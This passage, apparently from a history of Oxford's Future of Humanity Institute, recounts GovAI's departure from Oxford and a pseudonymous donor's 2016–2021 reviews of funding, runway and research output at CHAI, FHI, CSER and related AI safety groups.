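The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) solved the problem by leaving Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation. It had begun in 2017 as an FHI programme under the political scientist Allan Dafoe and had grown into the institute's largest team. Sandberg says GovAI wanted to escape the faculty's restrictions. The move also allowed Dafoe to take a job at the AI company DeepMind.

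GovAI gave up the prestige of the Oxford name and had to pay for its own administration. It had about $3.5 million in cash at the end of 2021, enough for two or three years, and could hire without a philosophy faculty's approval. It has kept growing. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI reports its largest-ever group of year-long visitors, a new London office, and plans for a larger presence in Washington in 2026.

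The rest of FHI considered leaving too, but its staff were reluctant to give up their connection to Oxford. They also discussed moving to the physics faculty or to one of Oxford's colleges, but neither plan worked out. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

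## What did Larks' annual reviews conclude about giving to CHAI, FHI and CSER?

Larks, a pseudonymous donor who worked in investment, reviewed AI safety organisations every December from 2016 to 2021 to decide where to give. Between 2016 and 2019 he chose FHI once and CHAI twice, and never chose CSER. He cared about how much good research a centre produced for its budget and whether it needed more money, and did not mention university overhead as a reason for any of these choices.

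### How the reviews worked

Larks read the papers each organisation had produced over twelve months, judged how useful they were, and compared that with what the organisation had spent. He likened the job to that of GiveWell, which can count years of life, or a securities analyst, who can count profits. But nobody can measure how much a paper reduces the risk from AI, so his conclusions depended heavily on his own judgement. He gave extra credit to papers that nobody outside the safety field would have written.

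Most of the papers had several authors from different organisations. Larks gave most of the credit to the first author's organisation, and if an author belonged to both a university and an existential-risk group, he credited the group. This makes university centres look better, since the university pays the salaries of some of the people whose work is credited to the centres.

His second measure was runway, meaning cash and pledged funding divided by the next year's budget. In 2019, for example, CHAI had about $4.65 million and planned to spend $2.15 million the next year, a runway of 2.2 years. Larks treated a short runway as a sign of urgency. He thought large reserves held back money that could fund research now and let an organisation ignore its donors.

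Larks at first thought a year's reserves were enough. A reader objected that a charity with one fundraising drive a year would then come close to bankruptcy every year, and Larks raised his figure to about 18 months. Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research group, added that short reserves could deter senior people with families and mortgages. Another reader worried that short reserves reward work that looks impressive quickly.

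Runway, the length of time an organisation's reserves would last, is a poor measure of a university centre's finances. The Global Priorities Institute told Larks that runway meant little for it because it had to fund each post in full before hiring. He suspected the same was true of CSER, which was funded by grants with different end dates.

### Whether the comparison counted overhead

Larks gave no indirect-cost rate for any university in his reviews from 2016 to 2019, and commenters didn't ask for one. In 2018, he used "overhead" to mean the paperwork of applying for grants.

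Larks largely didn't need to know a centre's overhead rate. Suppose a centre spends $2 million and produces 20 good papers, at $100,000 each. If the $2 million includes the university's overhead charges, the $100,000 does too, and a donor who also marked the centre down for its overhead rate would count the same cost twice.

The comparison is inaccurate if the university takes its share before the money reaches the centre's accounts. With a 10.5% fee, donors would have had to give $2.23 million for the centre to receive $2 million, and each paper would have cost them about $112,000. Larks did not state whether the centres' figures were before or after such charges.

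A centre's budget can also understate the cost of its research. If the university pays a professor $300,000 from its own funds and the centre's budget leaves this out, the 20 papers cost $2.3 million. A donor can reasonably ignore the $300,000 as long as the university would keep paying it, but the omission makes the centre look more efficient than a nonprofit that has to pay all its staff itself.

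In a discussion under the 2019 review, the chief operating officer of one such nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained that about $0.8 million of its planned spending for 2020 would go on rent, equipment, insurance, accounting, legal work and similar costs. Rent was just over half of that. MIRI planned to spend $6.8 million in total, so its overhead rate was 13% of the remaining $6 million. It also budgeted $1.4 million for staff outside research. If all of that is counted as overhead too, the rate rises to 48%, which is much closer to what a university charges. The true rate depends on how much of those people's time went on administration.

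In 2018, Larks wrote that Oxford's rule requiring funding in advance made research at FHI and the Global Priorities Institute significantly more expensive to support. He added that hiring in the San Francisco Bay Area wasn't cheap either.

### What he found at each centre

| Review | CHAI | FHI | CSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Over $5m at launch | £1.1m spent | No research published |
| 2017 | Not seeking money | Left out at its own request | About £750,000 a year |
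| 2018 | About $3m budgeted for 2019; 2 years' runway | Large new grant over three years | About $1m a year; 1.25 years' runway |
| 2019 | $2m spent; 2.2 years' runway | No reply about donations | £801,000 spent in 2018–19 |
| 2021 | About 6 years' runway | No financial disclosure | $1.3m spent |

In 2016, Larks saw no point in giving **CHAI** more money because it had started with over $5 million. He argued that if it couldn't produce good research with that, extra donations were unlikely to help, and if it could, donors could reconsider a year or two later. He first reviewed it in detail in 2018, and the quality and volume of its work impressed him. He also thanked it for being unusually open about its finances.

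CHAI's figures show how rough a runway estimate can be. Two years' reserves on a $3 million budget would be about $6 million, but CHAI then spent only $2 million in 2019, and at that rate the same money would have lasted three years. By 2021, after Open Philanthropy's grant of about $12 million, CHAI could clearly wait for more donations.

**FHI** had the opposite problem. Larks admired its research but learned less and less about its finances. Riedel and Deibel lend his opinion of the research some support. They counted citations for 2016 to 2020 and found FHI far ahead of other groups in strategic and other non-technical work on AI safety. In 2018 Larks reported a new Open Philanthropy grant of $13.4 million. Anders Sandberg's history of the institute puts that year's funding at £13.3 million, so one of the two sources probably has the wrong currency.

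In his 2018, 2019 and 2020 reviews, Larks thought FHI was short of talent more than money. By the 2020 review the hiring freeze had begun, so FHI lacked permission to hire people. FHI nevertheless told him in December 2020 that it would appreciate donations, though it could not share financial information. A year later he knew about the fundraising ban but not the reason for it.

**CSER** had published no research on its website by December 2016, four years after its founders announced it. Larks called this somewhat disappointing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then its executive director, later replied that the first researcher had arrived only in autumn 2015 and that peer review takes time. That seems a fair defence, since a centre's age is a poor guide to how much it should have published if it spent its first years raising money.

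Once CSER's papers came out, Larks complained that their subjects were too scattered. After the 2018 review, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed 14 publications it had missed. The list shows that Larks had undercounted CSER's work, but it also supports his complaint, since it includes papers on waterbird conservation, invasive species and disaster victims in China and Japan. These may be good papers, but they aren't what someone donating to reduce AI risk wants to fund.

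### What academic centres do well and badly

Larks believed that making AI safer depended mainly on AI researchers taking the problem seriously, and that good technical papers were the way to persuade them. A university centre has an obvious advantage in doing this. He thought CHAI dealt with mainstream machine learning better than most safety groups, and it had people at other universities, including Princeton and Cornell. CHAI published so much that he could review only a sample, so his summaries understated its output.

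CHAI also trained people, which a count of papers doesn't measure. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student there, ran a weekly newsletter summarising new alignment research, and Larks said he could not praise it highly enough. CHAI lost Shah when he graduated and went to DeepMind, but this was arguably the kind of result that people who donated to make AI safer had wanted.

The main drawback is that academics work on what interests them and their field. Larks noted that a considerable part of CHAI's work concerned nearer-term problems, which he considered less important. For instance, he thought private companies already had good reasons to make self-driving cars safe.

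Peer review can also hide the point of a paper. Larks's example was *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which Michael Cohen wrote with colleagues at FHI and DeepMind. Their blog post about the paper explains that the work addresses "mesa-optimisers", systems that develop goals of their own during training, but the term never appears in the paper. Larks called the paper excellent, but he guessed that the term was left out because of reviewers and thought the omission made the paper's significance much harder to see.

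A donor also has less influence over academics than over a nonprofit's employees. To attract good people, the Global Priorities Institute let its staff spend half their time on other projects. Many of CHAI's papers came from affiliated professors and students, some of whom would presumably have done similar work without the centre. It was also hard to tell which work to credit to CSER, where Larks found two papers by one of its researchers that didn't mention the centre.

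### Where he gave

Larks published his decisions in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, because he wanted readers to reach their own conclusions first. He named the recipients but not the amounts.

In 2016 Larks split his main donation between MIRI and FHI, giving somewhat more to MIRI, and gave a smaller sum to GCRI. He was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, but thought nobody else would do MIRI's. In 2017, after FHI asked him to leave it out, he chose MIRI and GCRI, with a much smaller gift to AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive.

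Larks stopped donating to MIRI in 2018 because it had decided to keep most of its research secret, which left him with nothing to judge. He gave instead to CHAI, which he thought had more use for money than FHI, even though CHAI already had enough to run for two years. He also gave to GCRI again after comparing it with CSER. Both groups studied several kinds of catastrophe and mostly wrote about strategy. GCRI had spent about $140,000 that year, roughly a seventh of CSER's budget, and Larks wasn't sure that CSER had produced more in total.

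In 2019 Larks chose CHAI again because there were few other ways to fund technical safety research, though he had some hesitation about its reserves. He also planned gifts to GCRI and to Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to break hard questions into parts that people can check. He wrote that FHI still did some of the best research, but he wasn't convinced that it needed money. He ruled out CSER as "just not focused enough" for a donor concerned with AI.

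That year he also planned his first donation to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and passes them on, often to individuals and small projects. Many of the best large organisations were already well funded, and the fund could reach people a private donor would never hear about. By 2021 the fund was his first choice, and BERI was a probable second. He was still willing to help academic researchers, but he now preferred to do so without paying a university.

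### How far to trust the method

Larks acknowledged that dividing a year's output by a year's spending gives the average value of a dollar. A donor needs to know how much an additional dollar would add. Suppose two centres each spend $1 million a year, and the first produces 20 good papers while the second produces 12. The first has already hired everyone it wants, so another $100,000 would add perhaps half a paper. The second could use the money to hire a strong candidate it can't otherwise afford, who would write two. The donation would then produce four times as many papers at the second centre, even though the first produces more per dollar on average.

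Runway only partly corrects for this, because it shows when a centre will run out of money but not what the centre would do with more. FHI is the clearest case. Its research was excellent and its reserves were large, but no donation could lift the hiring freeze. Larks avoided giving to it after 2017 mostly because it seemed well funded and told him little. These were good reasons that a donor who looked only at the quality of FHI's papers would have missed.

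Papers are also an incomplete measure of what a centre does. CSER gave evidence to the House of Lords and helped Cambridge students set up a parliamentary group for future generations. Larks gave little credit for such work, partly because outsiders can't tell who deserves the credit and partly because he thought pushing for regulation might turn AI researchers against safety. Someone who considers governments more important than he did should rate CSER higher.

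Even when judging papers, Larks was one person reading outside his own profession. He said he generally hadn't checked the proofs and couldn't follow some of the mathematics. As a result, he found essays on strategy easier to assess than technical work, though he thought the technical work was worth much more.

Larks also became less independent over time. In 2016 he had criticised Open Philanthropy for reviewing MIRI when its staff had close personal ties there. By 2021 he had many conflicts of interest of his own, and another ethical obligation prevented him from disclosing all of them. He told readers to assume that he might have a conflict with any organisation he covered. The warning was honest, but readers could not tell which of his judgements to discount.

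The 2021 review was Larks' last. His conflicts may be part of the reason, and the workload probably is too. He wrote the reviews alongside a full-time job and apologised each year for what he had missed, while the number of researchers and papers kept growing.

### CHAI and CSER since the last review

The runway figures from 2021 are now too old to guide a donation. If CHAI had kept spending at the same rate and raised nothing more, its six years of funding would last until about the end of 2027. But much of that funding was a five-year grant from Open Philanthropy that ends around 2026. CHAI's need for donations in 2026 therefore depends largely on whether Open Philanthropy renews its support.

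In 2019, CSER expected all its existing grants to end by mid-2024, so its current funding must be newer. Part of it comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose grant for the director's post should last until about July 2028. That grant makes CSER's leadership more secure than it was when Larks reviewed the centre, but it doesn't show whether CSER can pay for researchers.
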